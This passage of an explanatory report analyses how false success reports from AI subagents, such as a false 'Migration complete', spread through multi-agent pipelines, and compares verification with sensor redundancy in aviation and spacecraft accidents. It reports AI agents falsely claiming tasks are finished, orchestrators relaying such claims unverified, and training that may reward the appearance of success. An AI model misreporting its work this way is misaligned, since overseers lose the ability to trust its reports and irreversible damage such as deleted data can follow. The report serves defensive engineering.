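An orchestrator can also repeat a false report in full. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report released with Claude Opus 5, contains the acknowledgment, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model can relay subagents' claims unverified. The acknowledgment comes from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic asked to compare a draft of the card with its internal records. Mythos 5 attributed the finding to internal reports and preliminary measurements, and pointed out that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyze multi-agent settings. The card is evidence that the behavior occurs, but it doesn't give a rate.

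Once an orchestrator accepts a claim, other agents start to build on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed errors through a chain of four agents that produced financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's output, so the reviewer could not check figures against the filings. In the paper's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer describes "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

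Singh and Pawar altered 346 numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. At each stage, they tested whether GPT-4o could spot the error without sources, and whether a simple program could find it by comparing the text with reference values.

| Output the detector examined | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected |
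|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst and writer transformed the numbers, and the reviewer changed little. Even the program with the reference values found fewer errors in later stages. Part of the decline may be harmless, because the percentages use all 346 errors at every stage and so count an error as missed even if an agent left it out of its text. In a later experiment without any checks, about 39% of the planted errors were absent from the final report.

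A false completion report can be harder to recognize from its wording than a wrong number. "Migration complete" is plausible, while some of the altered percentages were obviously too large. But a false completion report can be easier to check late in the process. However often agents rephrase the claim, a program can still count the tables on the new server, as long as someone has kept the original list of twelve.

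### Does checking earlier work better?

Singh and Pawar also compared three setups, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. With no check, 60.7% of the planted errors survived in the final report. With a check after the last agent, 58.4% survived. With gates (checks between stages that can correct the work) at all three handoffs, 16.2% survived.

They conclude that when a pipeline verifies matters more than whether it does. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the final check could detect errors but couldn't correct them or send the report back. It could hardly have reduced the number of surviving errors, and the 2.3-point difference is probably random variation between runs. The gates passed corrections to the next agent, so they differed from the final check in what they could do as well as when they ran. A fairer comparison would include a final check that could return the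 report for correction.

The paper also gives a formula for how many errors should get past several gates. If s₁ is the share of errors that escape the gate at the first handoff, s₂ the share that escape at the second, and so on, then in a chain of n agents:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, so the formula predicts that 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6% would pass all three, but 23.1% did. Singh and Pawar compare the prediction with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final report, which makes the formula look more accurate. But the 16.2% leaves out errors that agents dropped even though no gate had flagged them, so 23.1% is the right figure for testing the gates.

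Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the gates fail independently, so that a second gate is as likely to catch an error the first gate missed as any other error. Converted to counts, the percentages show that the first gate missed 85 errors. If the gates had been independent, the other two would have caught about 48 of those, but they caught only five. Nearly all the errors they flagged were ones the first gate had already flagged.

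The gates used the same matching program, so a number in a format or unit it couldn't match at the first handoff could easily go unmatched at later ones. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. Three verifiers that all read "Migration complete" would have the same problem.

The counts also show that most of the errors were no longer in the text by the last gate. This changes how to read that gate's miss rate of 89.3%, which is the main basis for the claim that errors become almost impossible to catch once they are part of the prose.

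| Position of the gate | Planted errors still in the text | Errors the gate flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 335 | 261 | 78% |
| After the analyst | 243 | 179 | 74% |
| After the writer | 85 | 37 | 44% |

Assuming that every error a gate flagged was still in the text, the last gate caught 44% of the errors available to it, compared with the 10.7% the paper reports. Errors seem harder to catch in finished prose, but far from impossible.

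### Why some faults spread and others stop

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted five kinds of fault at the start of an arithmetic task with three to seven stages, where each stage needed the previous stage's result. They ran the task 750 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted how many later stages each fault corrupted.

| Planted fault | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | 6 stages | 7 stages |
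|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluted context, conflicting outputs or premature action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ambiguous assignment | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Tool error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Polluted context, conflicting outputs and premature action corrupted every later stage they could reach. Tool errors corrupted none, because the model did the calculation by hand when the tool failed. This is probably because a failed tool leaves an obvious gap that the model can fill from the numbers it still has, whereas a wrong value from an earlier stage can be used without any sign that it is wrong.

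A copy command that crashes is therefore less dangerous to the migration than one that fails silently. The subagent can try to repair a crash it sees, but a report of "Migration complete" after a silent failure gives the orchestrator a reason to move on.

Retrying didn't help with the silent faults, because the fault remained and produced the same error. Giving the model a trusted copy of the earlier value did help. In a separate set of runs, the model recovered from 67% of the non-tool faults with the trusted value, and from 8% with only the instruction to look for and correct errors. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra evidence. An orchestrator that is reminded to be skeptical but can't access the database is in a similar position to the model without the trusted value.

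The steady increase with the number of stages mostly follows from the design, because each stage depended on the one before. One model performed all the stages, so no separate agents handed off work. The contrast between tool errors and silent faults is more informative. It held in three Claude models of different strength, and it weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers presented the same arithmetic as a loan application. In that version, the model recovered from 70% of the tool errors but from none of the three silent faults.

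### Chains, stars and shared workspaces

The layout of a team determines which agents receive a false report and what other evidence they have. In a chain like the financial pipeline, every later agent works from the false claim, so an early error can affect more work than a late one. The later agents have nothing to compare the claim with unless developers also pass on the original source.

In a star-shaped team, a false report about the customer tables doesn't reach the subagent moving the invoices unless the orchestrator passes it on. The orchestrator may also detect that two reports conflict. But it is the only route to the user and to every other subagent, so its mistakes spread widely. If it accepts "Migration complete", it can repeat the claim in every new assignment, and the subagents may give its instructions more weight than they would give the original report.

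Agents in a shared workspace read and change the same files, notes or database. The subagent that is about to delete the old tables could count the new ones first, which it couldn't do in a chain that passed only messages. But it could instead rely on a shared note that the migration is complete. Singh and Pawar warn that an error in a persistent memory reaches every later agent that reads it. According to Jarmak, shared systems can keep errors local when they record where each claim came from and label its status. With a note such as "complete according to the copying subagent; not counted", the next agent would know what remains to be checked.

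These differences follow from what each agent can see. Their size is uncertain because Singh and Pawar tested only a chain, and OrchestraBench simulated a chain with one model. A star with a careful orchestrator could easily do better than a workspace full of unlabeled notes.

### How the risk adds up over five subtasks

An orchestrator usually combines several accepted results, and a single bad one can spoil the combined output. In the earlier example, about 16% of approved migrations (14 of 90) were bad with the verifier that missed 70% of bad migrations, and about 3% (2 of 78) were bad with the better verifier.

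Suppose a job needs five such subtasks and the orchestrator has accepted all of them. If the share of accepted work that is bad is q, and the subtasks fail independently, the chance that all five are sound is:

P(all five sound) = (1 − q)⁵

The chance that none of the five results is bad is (76/90)⁵, or about 43%, with the weaker verifier and (76/78)⁵, or about 88%, with the better one. The job becomes more likely than not to contain a bad result at five subtasks with the weaker verifier and at 27 with the better one.

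The subtasks in a real job may not fail independently. If the same faulty copy queue handles all five, they may tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where all five are sound or all five are bad, using the weaker verifier, the chance that all are sound rises from 43% to 84%. The average number of bad subtasks stays the same, but the failures are concentrated in fewer jobs. An orchestrator that compares the five reports would find no disagreement in the jobs that failed.

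Shared causes therefore have opposite effects on subtasks and checks. More jobs finish without faults when subtasks fail together, but more errors get through when checks miss the same ones, as Singh and Pawar's gates did. A developer who assumes independence throughout will underestimate both numbers.

More honest subagents would reduce the risk at its source. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier Anthropic models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

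### What it costs to undo

The damage from a false success depends on what agents do before someone discovers it. If the orchestrator counts the tables before it orders the deletion, a subagent only has to copy the missing three. If the deletion has already happened, someone has to restore the three tables from a backup and work out which later changes the backup lacks. Restoring them may not be possible. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data.

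Other agents may meanwhile have used the incomplete database to write reports, send invoices or update other records. Restoring the tables doesn't correct that work. Someone has to find each result that depended on the missing data, which is difficult if the handoffs recorded conclusions without their sources. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that early errors in long plans compound over every later step.

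The same report distinguishes three settings by who can intervene. When one organization runs all the agents, it can stop them and repair their shared records. When several organizations use a common platform under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, no central authority controls the system. Suppose the company's orchestrator tells a customer's agent that the customer's records are safe on the new server, and the agent then deletes the customer's own copy. The company can send a correction but can't reverse the deletion.

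## How false sensor signals misled automated controllers

The orchestrator that orders the old tables deleted acts on a report about a database it cannot inspect. The computers that fly aircraft and land spacecraft are similarly limited, because they get altitude, speed and orientation only from sensors. Several have caused accidents by responding as designed to a false signal. Public inquiries have reconstructed these accidents, often to the second.

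### Control loops and the ways sensors fail

An automated controller works in a loop. A sensor measures something, the controller compares the reading with a target and acts on the difference, and the action changes what the sensor measures. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when its thermometer reads 17°C and turns it off at 20°C.

The thermostat controls the reading, so it controls the room only as well as the thermometer measures it. Suppose the thermometer has a bias, which is a constant error b:

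reading = true temperature + b

A thermostat set to 20°C adjusts the heating until its thermometer reads 20°C. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the room stays at 17°C while the display shows 20°C.

A spike is a brief false value. It hardly affects a heater, which responds slowly, but it can do great harm if the software stores it or if it triggers an irreversible action. A stuck value stays the same while the real quantity changes, so a thermometer stuck at 17°C keeps the heating on indefinitely. Saturation is a temporary version of this, in which the reading stays at the sensor's maximum while the real quantity is above its range.

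A signal can also show a command instead of its effect. A lamp that lights up when the thermostat sends power to the boiler doesn't show whether the boiler is burning.

In 1979, an indicator light misled human operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open after the control system had signaled it to close. The light in the control room showed only the signal, not the valve's position, so when it went out the operators thought the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and the operators, who also misread other instruments, cut back the emergency supply. About half of the reactor core melted.

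Controllers also use sensor readings to move from one stage of an operation to the next, as a pipeline does with a completion report. A false reading that ends a stage can do lasting damage even if the sensor recovers a moment later, whereas in a continuous loop the next correct reading can often undo the effect of a false one.

### A landing signal from 1,500 meters up

Of the accidents described here, the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander is the closest match to premature termination. The lander reached Mars on December 3, 1999. It stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, as planned, but never resumed contact. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at JPL, the NASA laboratory responsible for the mission, found that the software had probably shut down the descent engines in mid-air.

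Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signaled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, and two touchdown readings in a row from any one leg counted as a landing.

The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, and the movement could make the sensors briefly signal touchdown. In many tests, these false signals lasted 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two touchdown readings in a row, one of 10 to 20 milliseconds sometimes did, and a shorter one never did.

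The engineers knew that sensors could give false signals, so the software was not supposed to use the touchdown data until the radar detected an altitude of 40 meters. JPL describes how the software could shut down the engines anyway:

1. The legs unfold, a sensor gives a false signal, and the software stores "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The false signal ends and the sensor reads correctly again, but the stored value doesn't change.
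3. About a minute later, the radar detects 40 meters. The software checks whether any sensor is wrongly signaling touchdown, finds none, and treats all three as healthy.
4. The software now has a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, so it shuts down the engines.

The third step checked the sensor's current reading, but the fourth based its decision on the stored one. At that point the lander would still have been descending at about 13 meters per second, and it would have hit the ground at 20 to 22 meters per second. One line of code to reset the stored value would have prevented this, and the engineers added it to the next lander's software.

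Several tests and reviews came close to finding the error. The system requirements included a rule against using the sensor data too early, but the engineers left it out of the software requirements, so nobody tested it. In June 1998, technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but a wiring error blocked the sensor signals. They corrected the wiring and confirmed that pushing on a footpad registered as a touchdown, but they didn't unfold the legs again. In another test, the software correctly ignored a sensor that was permanently on. This gave the engineers some confidence in the design, although a brief signal was the more dangerous fault.

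Before the landing, a safety team had listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. The error was discovered only after the loss, when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early and released it, and the engines still shut down prematurely later in the test.

The board had "little doubt" about the cause, but couldn't confirm it or rule out others because the lander sent no data during its descent. Two further tests on the next lander, at temperatures like those on Mars, each produced at least one false signal long enough to shut down the engines.

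### A negative altitude over Mars

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), sent data as it descended to Mars on October 19, 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report, uses that data to trace the error from its origin to the crash.

The software calculated the lander's orientation by adding up the rotation rates from a motion sensor. When the parachute inflated, the lander swung faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor raised a saturation flag, and while the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning at the sensor's maximum rate. The engineers thought the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016), it lasted about a second.

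During that second the lander was swinging back and forth, but the software calculated its orientation as if it were turning steadily in one direction. The resulting estimate was off by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down. At the same rate, a 15-millisecond flag would have added only about 2.5 degrees. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag.

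The error had no serious effect until the radar came on almost a minute later. The radar measured the distance r to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted it to an altitude h using the estimated angle θ between that axis and the vertical:

h = r × cos θ

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the software converted the radar's correct distance reading of 3.7 kilometers into an altitude of about −3.6 kilometers, which would put the lander deep underground.

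| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute; the motion sensor saturates soon afterwards |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground |
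| 14:48:05 | Expected time of landing |

The consistency check compared the radar data with the motion sensor's estimates and correctly detected a conflict. After more than five seconds of disagreement, the software used the radar data anyway, because the lander couldn't land without it. The designers had considered only that the radar might be wrong, so the software never checked the orientation estimate and kept combining a correct distance with a false angle.

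Each remaining step followed from the negative altitude. The lander was supposed to release its parachute below a certain height, and any negative number met that condition. The thrusters were supposed to stop when the lander's energy was low enough. For each kilogram of the lander, with g as Martian gravity and v as its vertical speed, that energy is:

energy = g × h + v² / 2

The Schiaparelli Mars lander's software calculated a large negative altitude, which made its estimate of total energy negative, so it shut down the thrusters as soon as its control logic allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters had run for 3 seconds instead of 30, and that the lander switched on the systems meant for use on the ground. It was still about 3.7 kilometers up, and it crashed at roughly 540 kilometers per hour.

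### One sensor in charge of an airliner

Two Boeing 737 accidents began with a fault in one of a pair of sensors. In both, the other sensor was available, but the automatic system didn't compare the two sensors' readings.

On February 25, 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with its autothrottle, the system that controls engine thrust, switched on. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one read −8 feet, far below the true height, and labeled the reading as valid. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle used the left altimeter by default and would have switched to the right one only if the left had reported an error.

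In a normal landing, the autothrottle reduces the engines to minimum thrust below 27 feet. A false reading of −8 feet made it do this during the approach. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was accurate, so it kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path as the aircraft slowed. Both systems responded correctly to the heights they received, but those heights were different.

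The pilots could have noticed the problem. The left display showed −8 feet, both main displays showed the autothrottle's mode as "RETARD", and the speed fell below the selected 144 knots. But they were still working through the landing checklist, and the aircraft had joined the descent path from above, where low thrust is normal at first. They reacted only when a stall warning sounded at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took control, apparently interrupting him, and the autothrottle pulled them back. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning, too late to recover. The crash killed nine people and injured 120.

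The Dutch Safety Board never found out why the altimeter failed. It attributed the accident to a combination of circumstances, including the pilots' failure to monitor their speed, so the false reading was necessary for the crash but didn't cause it alone. In 2004, Boeing had discussed two earlier cases in which the same mode started at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided there was no safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in.

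In the second accident, the pilots did intervene, but the system repeatedly overrode their corrections. Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* (2019), a summary by the Australian agency that assisted the Indonesian inquiry.

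The faulty sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls. The 737 MAX's MCAS software moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to lower the nose when the angle became too large. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. That sensor, a refurbished replacement, had a bias of 21 degrees, according to the inquiry findings reported in AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*.

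The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, explains how one constant sensor error made MCAS issue repeated commands. Pilots could counter MCAS with a switch that moved the stabilizer back. When they released the switch, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it lowered the nose again because the reading was still high. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so the movements could add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

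Every 737 MAX should have had a warning that its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The day before Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, another crew had also dealt with faulty sensor readings on the same aircraft. According to the Indonesian findings reprinted by AirInsight, they switched off the stabilizer's electric motor and finished the flight by turning the trim wheel by hand. The flight and maintenance logs didn't properly record the problem, so the next crew took off without knowing about it.

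Less than five months later, a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor again activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the plane crashed. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX.

### When several units didn't help

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth. To guard against false readings, the aircraft compared data on its speed, altitude and angle of attack from three separate units. One unit began to send spikes in its data and labeled many of them as valid. Some spikes gave an angle of attack of about 50 degrees while the aircraft was in level flight.

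The flight computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack values, and they compared all three to check whether one differed too much from the others. If one did, they ignored the current values for 1.2 seconds and used the last good average. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected the source of that value for the rest of the flight.

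The filter handled single spikes and lasting errors, but if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used it. This happened twice on Flight 72, and each time the computers pushed the nose down sharply. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they weren't wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. The pilots regained control and landed at a nearby airfield.

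Australian investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this gap had caused an A330 or A340 to pitch down, so the filter was very reliable in ordinary use. Its designers had tested it against the kinds of spikes they expected, which did not include a pair 1.2 seconds apart.

Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket, on flight 501, carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one active and one in reserve. Both ran software from the slower-accelerating Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence on June 4, 1996, the software tried to store a number related to horizontal speed in a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. The software treated the error as a hardware failure and shut the unit down.

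The reserve unit had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit sent diagnostic data about its failure, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and then destroyed itself.

The gyroscopes and accelerometers in both units were working correctly. The false signal came from the software that processed their measurements, in a calculation that served no purpose after liftoff. The designers had added the second unit so that it could take over if the first had a random hardware fault. But both units ran the same software, so the same flaw stopped both, which is called a common-mode failure. Before the flight, no one had tested the units' software on a realistic Ariane 5 trajectory, which would have exposed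 the error.

### The standard protections

Engineers have four standard ways to prevent a false signal from causing harm. Each was missing in at least one of these accidents, and three were present but failed in others.

| Protection | Missing | Present but failed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing independent sensors | Turkish Airlines 1951, Lion Air 610 | Qantas 72, Ariane 501 |
| Checking whether a value is plausible | Schiaparelli's altitude and orientation | Mars Polar Lander's sensor check |
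| Labeling data as valid or invalid | Ariane 501's diagnostic data | Turkish Airlines 1951, Qantas 72 |
| Limiting what the controller can do | Lion Air 610 | – |

**Independent sensors.** With three sensors, a controller can take the middle value, which stays correct if any one of them fails. Suppose each sensor has a probability p of giving a false value, and the three fail independently. The middle value can be false only if at least two sensors are false, and the probability of that is:

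P(at least two false) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, this probability is about 3 in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three sensors at once, the probability rises to about 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times higher, and adding more sensors of the same kind would barely reduce it. Ariane's two units were an extreme case, because the error that stopped one was certain to stop the other.

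A safety analysis can also assume that a malfunction requires two independent failures when one is enough. According to the Indonesian findings, Boeing treated the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor and a false reading as independent events, and judged the combination too unlikely to be a concern. That calculation didn't apply to MCAS, which a single false reading could activate.

When two sensors disagree, the controller may be unable to tell which one is wrong, so it needs a safe way to operate without them. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and not to activate because of a single false reading, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. When Schiaparelli's radar and motion sensor disagreed, its software had no safe alternative because it could not land without the radar. Tolker-Nielsen argues that the designers could have added a backup mode that also used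 the radar to measure the lander's tilt, which might have allowed a soft landing.

By the time of the Amsterdam crash, Boeing was delivering some 737s with software that compared readings from the two radio altimeters and reduced thrust for landing only if they agreed to within 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had an autothrottle from another manufacturer that couldn't run this software. In tests after the accident, the comparison didn't always prevent the autothrottle from entering the unwanted thrust-reduction mode.

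A sensor reading can be impossible in itself or impossible given the one before it. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several plausibility checks for later landers: altitude can't be negative, it can't drop from 3.7 kilometers to below zero in a second, and a lander can't accelerate downward faster than gravity. Schiaparelli's computer estimated that the lander was upside down, but it also had evidence against this, because an upside-down lander wouldn't have received radar echoes from the ground.

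These checks take little computation, but they miss wrong values that look reasonable. A sensor with a constant bias can give believable readings throughout a flight, and only comparison with a second source will reveal the error. A check also has to examine the value that the controller will use. Mars Polar Lander's software checked a sensor after it had recovered, then acted on the signal it had given a minute earlier.

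**Validity labels.** Many sensors send a label with each reading to say whether it is usable. The sensor usually sets this label itself, so a wrong reading is still labeled "valid" if the sensor can't detect the fault, as happened with the altimeter reading of −8 feet. The autothrottle would switch to the second altimeter only if the first one's reading was labeled invalid, so the backup gave no protection against this fault.

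The label also has no effect if the receiving software ignores it. The Dutch Safety Board had the eight approved versions of the 737's autothrottle software tested and found that the newer manufacturer's system could reduce thrust in response to heights labeled as not computed, which the design was supposed to prevent. On Schiaparelli, the saturation flag was correct when it first appeared, but the software responded by substituting a number that was worse than no reading, and the flag stayed up far too long.

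A **limit on authority** reduces the damage if false data gets past the other three protections and into a decision. The FAA required several such limits for MCAS. Once MCAS has acted on a high angle of attack, it now can't act again until the angle has returned to normal. It must also stop moving the stabilizer while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose.

As part of its review, the FAA also required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabilizer fault no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing added a monitor that compares the commands of the two flight control computers and shuts off erroneous ones. The original designs in both 737 accidents had relied on pilots to notice and correct a fault in time.

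Limits work well for a control that moves gradually, such as a stabilizer, although they are harder to apply to a lander's engines, which have to stop completely on landing. Waiting for more evidence of touchdown would have made a premature shutdown less likely, but Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching down or risk tipping over.

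## Where the sensor comparison holds and where it fails

An orchestrator that accepts a false "Migration complete" message resembles an autothrottle that accepts a false height reading of −8 feet, because neither checks its input against another source before acting. A developer who wants to borrow the aviation engineers' protections first has to work out which parts of the pipeline correspond to which parts of the aircraft system.

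| Control system | Pipeline | In the invented migration |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to measure | End state | Tables on the new server |
| Sensor reading | Completion report | "Migration complete" |
| Validity label | Status field | "success" |
| Controller | Orchestrator | The agent that orders the deletion |
| Plausibility check | Verifier that reads only the report | The verifier that approved nine tables |
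| Second sensor | Verifier that inspects the end state | A verifier that counts the tables |
| Voter | Rule that combines several verdicts | Two of three verifiers must approve |

The word "verifier" therefore covers both a plausibility check and a second sensor, which are protections of very different strength.

### What carries over

Both kinds of controller can act on a single source. MCAS could lower the nose of a 737 MAX based on one sensor, and the deletion can start based on one subagent's report. Both can also mistake a command for its effect. The light at Three Mile Island showed only that a relief valve had been commanded to close, and an "accepted" message from a copy queue shows only that the queue has taken the request.

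Both controllers may lack a usable signal for "unknown". The faulty altimeter labeled its reading as valid, and the agents in AppWorld could write only "success" or "fail". Adding an "unknown" value helps only if the controller can respond to it safely. Schiaparelli had no safe response available, but the company can keep its old tables for another day by using some extra storage.

The last similarity is that a sensor and an agent can both trigger steps that nobody can reverse, such as shutting down a lander's engines or deleting the only copy of a table.

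### Where a report differs from a reading

Unlike an altimeter, a subagent may have been trained in a way that rewarded the appearance of success, which would push its errors toward reporting unfinished work as finished. Sensors can be biased too, but an engineer who knows that a thermometer reads 3 degrees too high can subtract 3, and there is no similar way to correct a subagent's report of "Migration complete".

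Engineers can also measure how often a type of sensor fails and expect a similar rate next year if conditions stay the same. Failure rates for agents depend heavily on the model and the task. In *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents with separate roles, verifiers accepted 49.4% of incomplete work, and the rate ranged from 36% to 77% depending on which company's model did the checking. These figures exclude the 942 of 2,025 runs in which the verifier gave no valid verdict. Replacing a model is therefore like installing a different sensor, even if nothing else in the pipeline changes.

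Engineers can use physics to judge a single sensor reading. A lander's altitude can't be −3.6 kilometers, whatever caused the reading. An agent's report of "Migration complete" breaks no physical law, and a false report can be as plausible as a true one. Some false reports can still be caught with simple rules. For example, nine copy commands can't copy twelve tables if each command copies one, and a large table can't cross a slow network in a second. But someone has to write these rules for each kind of job, whereas the same physical laws apply to every lander.

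Most sensors return only a number, but an orchestrator can ask a subagent which tables it copied and request the output of the final count. In some of the coding sessions described earlier, agents admitted to false reports. But the answers come from the same model that made the report, and they may also be false. The most useful questions are ones whose answers the harness can check, such as which command produced the count.

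### A subagent as an actuator

The comparison has a more basic weakness because a sensor observes a process that something else carries out, whereas a subagent moves the tables and then reports on its own work. A subagent is closer to an actuator, the part of a control system that does the work, such as a valve or a motor. But it also supplies the confirmation that the work is done, and it partly determines what counts as done.

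A subagent acts as well as reports, so it needs a different safeguard from a sensor. The usual safeguard for an actuator is a separate instrument that measures the result. In the migration, the equivalent is a query to the new server that the copying subagent neither runs nor summarizes. With a sensor, the natural protection is to add two more and take the majority reading, but three subagents doing the same migration would triple the work and could interfere with one another.

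### Do separately written programs fail independently?

Three sensors protect an aircraft only if they rarely fail together, which is reasonable to expect of parts that wear out. The abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this doesn't follow for software, whose failures come from design mistakes.

Engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested its main assumption, that the versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program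 had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on one million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If they failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same test follows from their individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇:

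P(no failures) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more) = 1 − P(no failures) − P(exactly one)

If the programs failed independently, they would share about 127 failures in a million tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs, because some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong in the same way. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others covered only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. The students had not copied from one another, and the shared faults the researchers had analyzed all involved programs from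 both universities.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper covered one small program and concluded that voting may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it never helps. Butler and Finelli added in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

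Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when about 115 such failures were expected. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

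Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173. A fairer summary may be that 44% of single programs failed at least once, compared with 32% of the groups of three. Voting couldn't remove a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

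### How often language models make the same error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

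Random choice among wrong options is a weak baseline for shared errors, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this by estimating how tempting each option was from the answers of the other models in their sample. Even after this correction, pairs of models shared more errors than chance predicts across 38 models and ten benchmarks.

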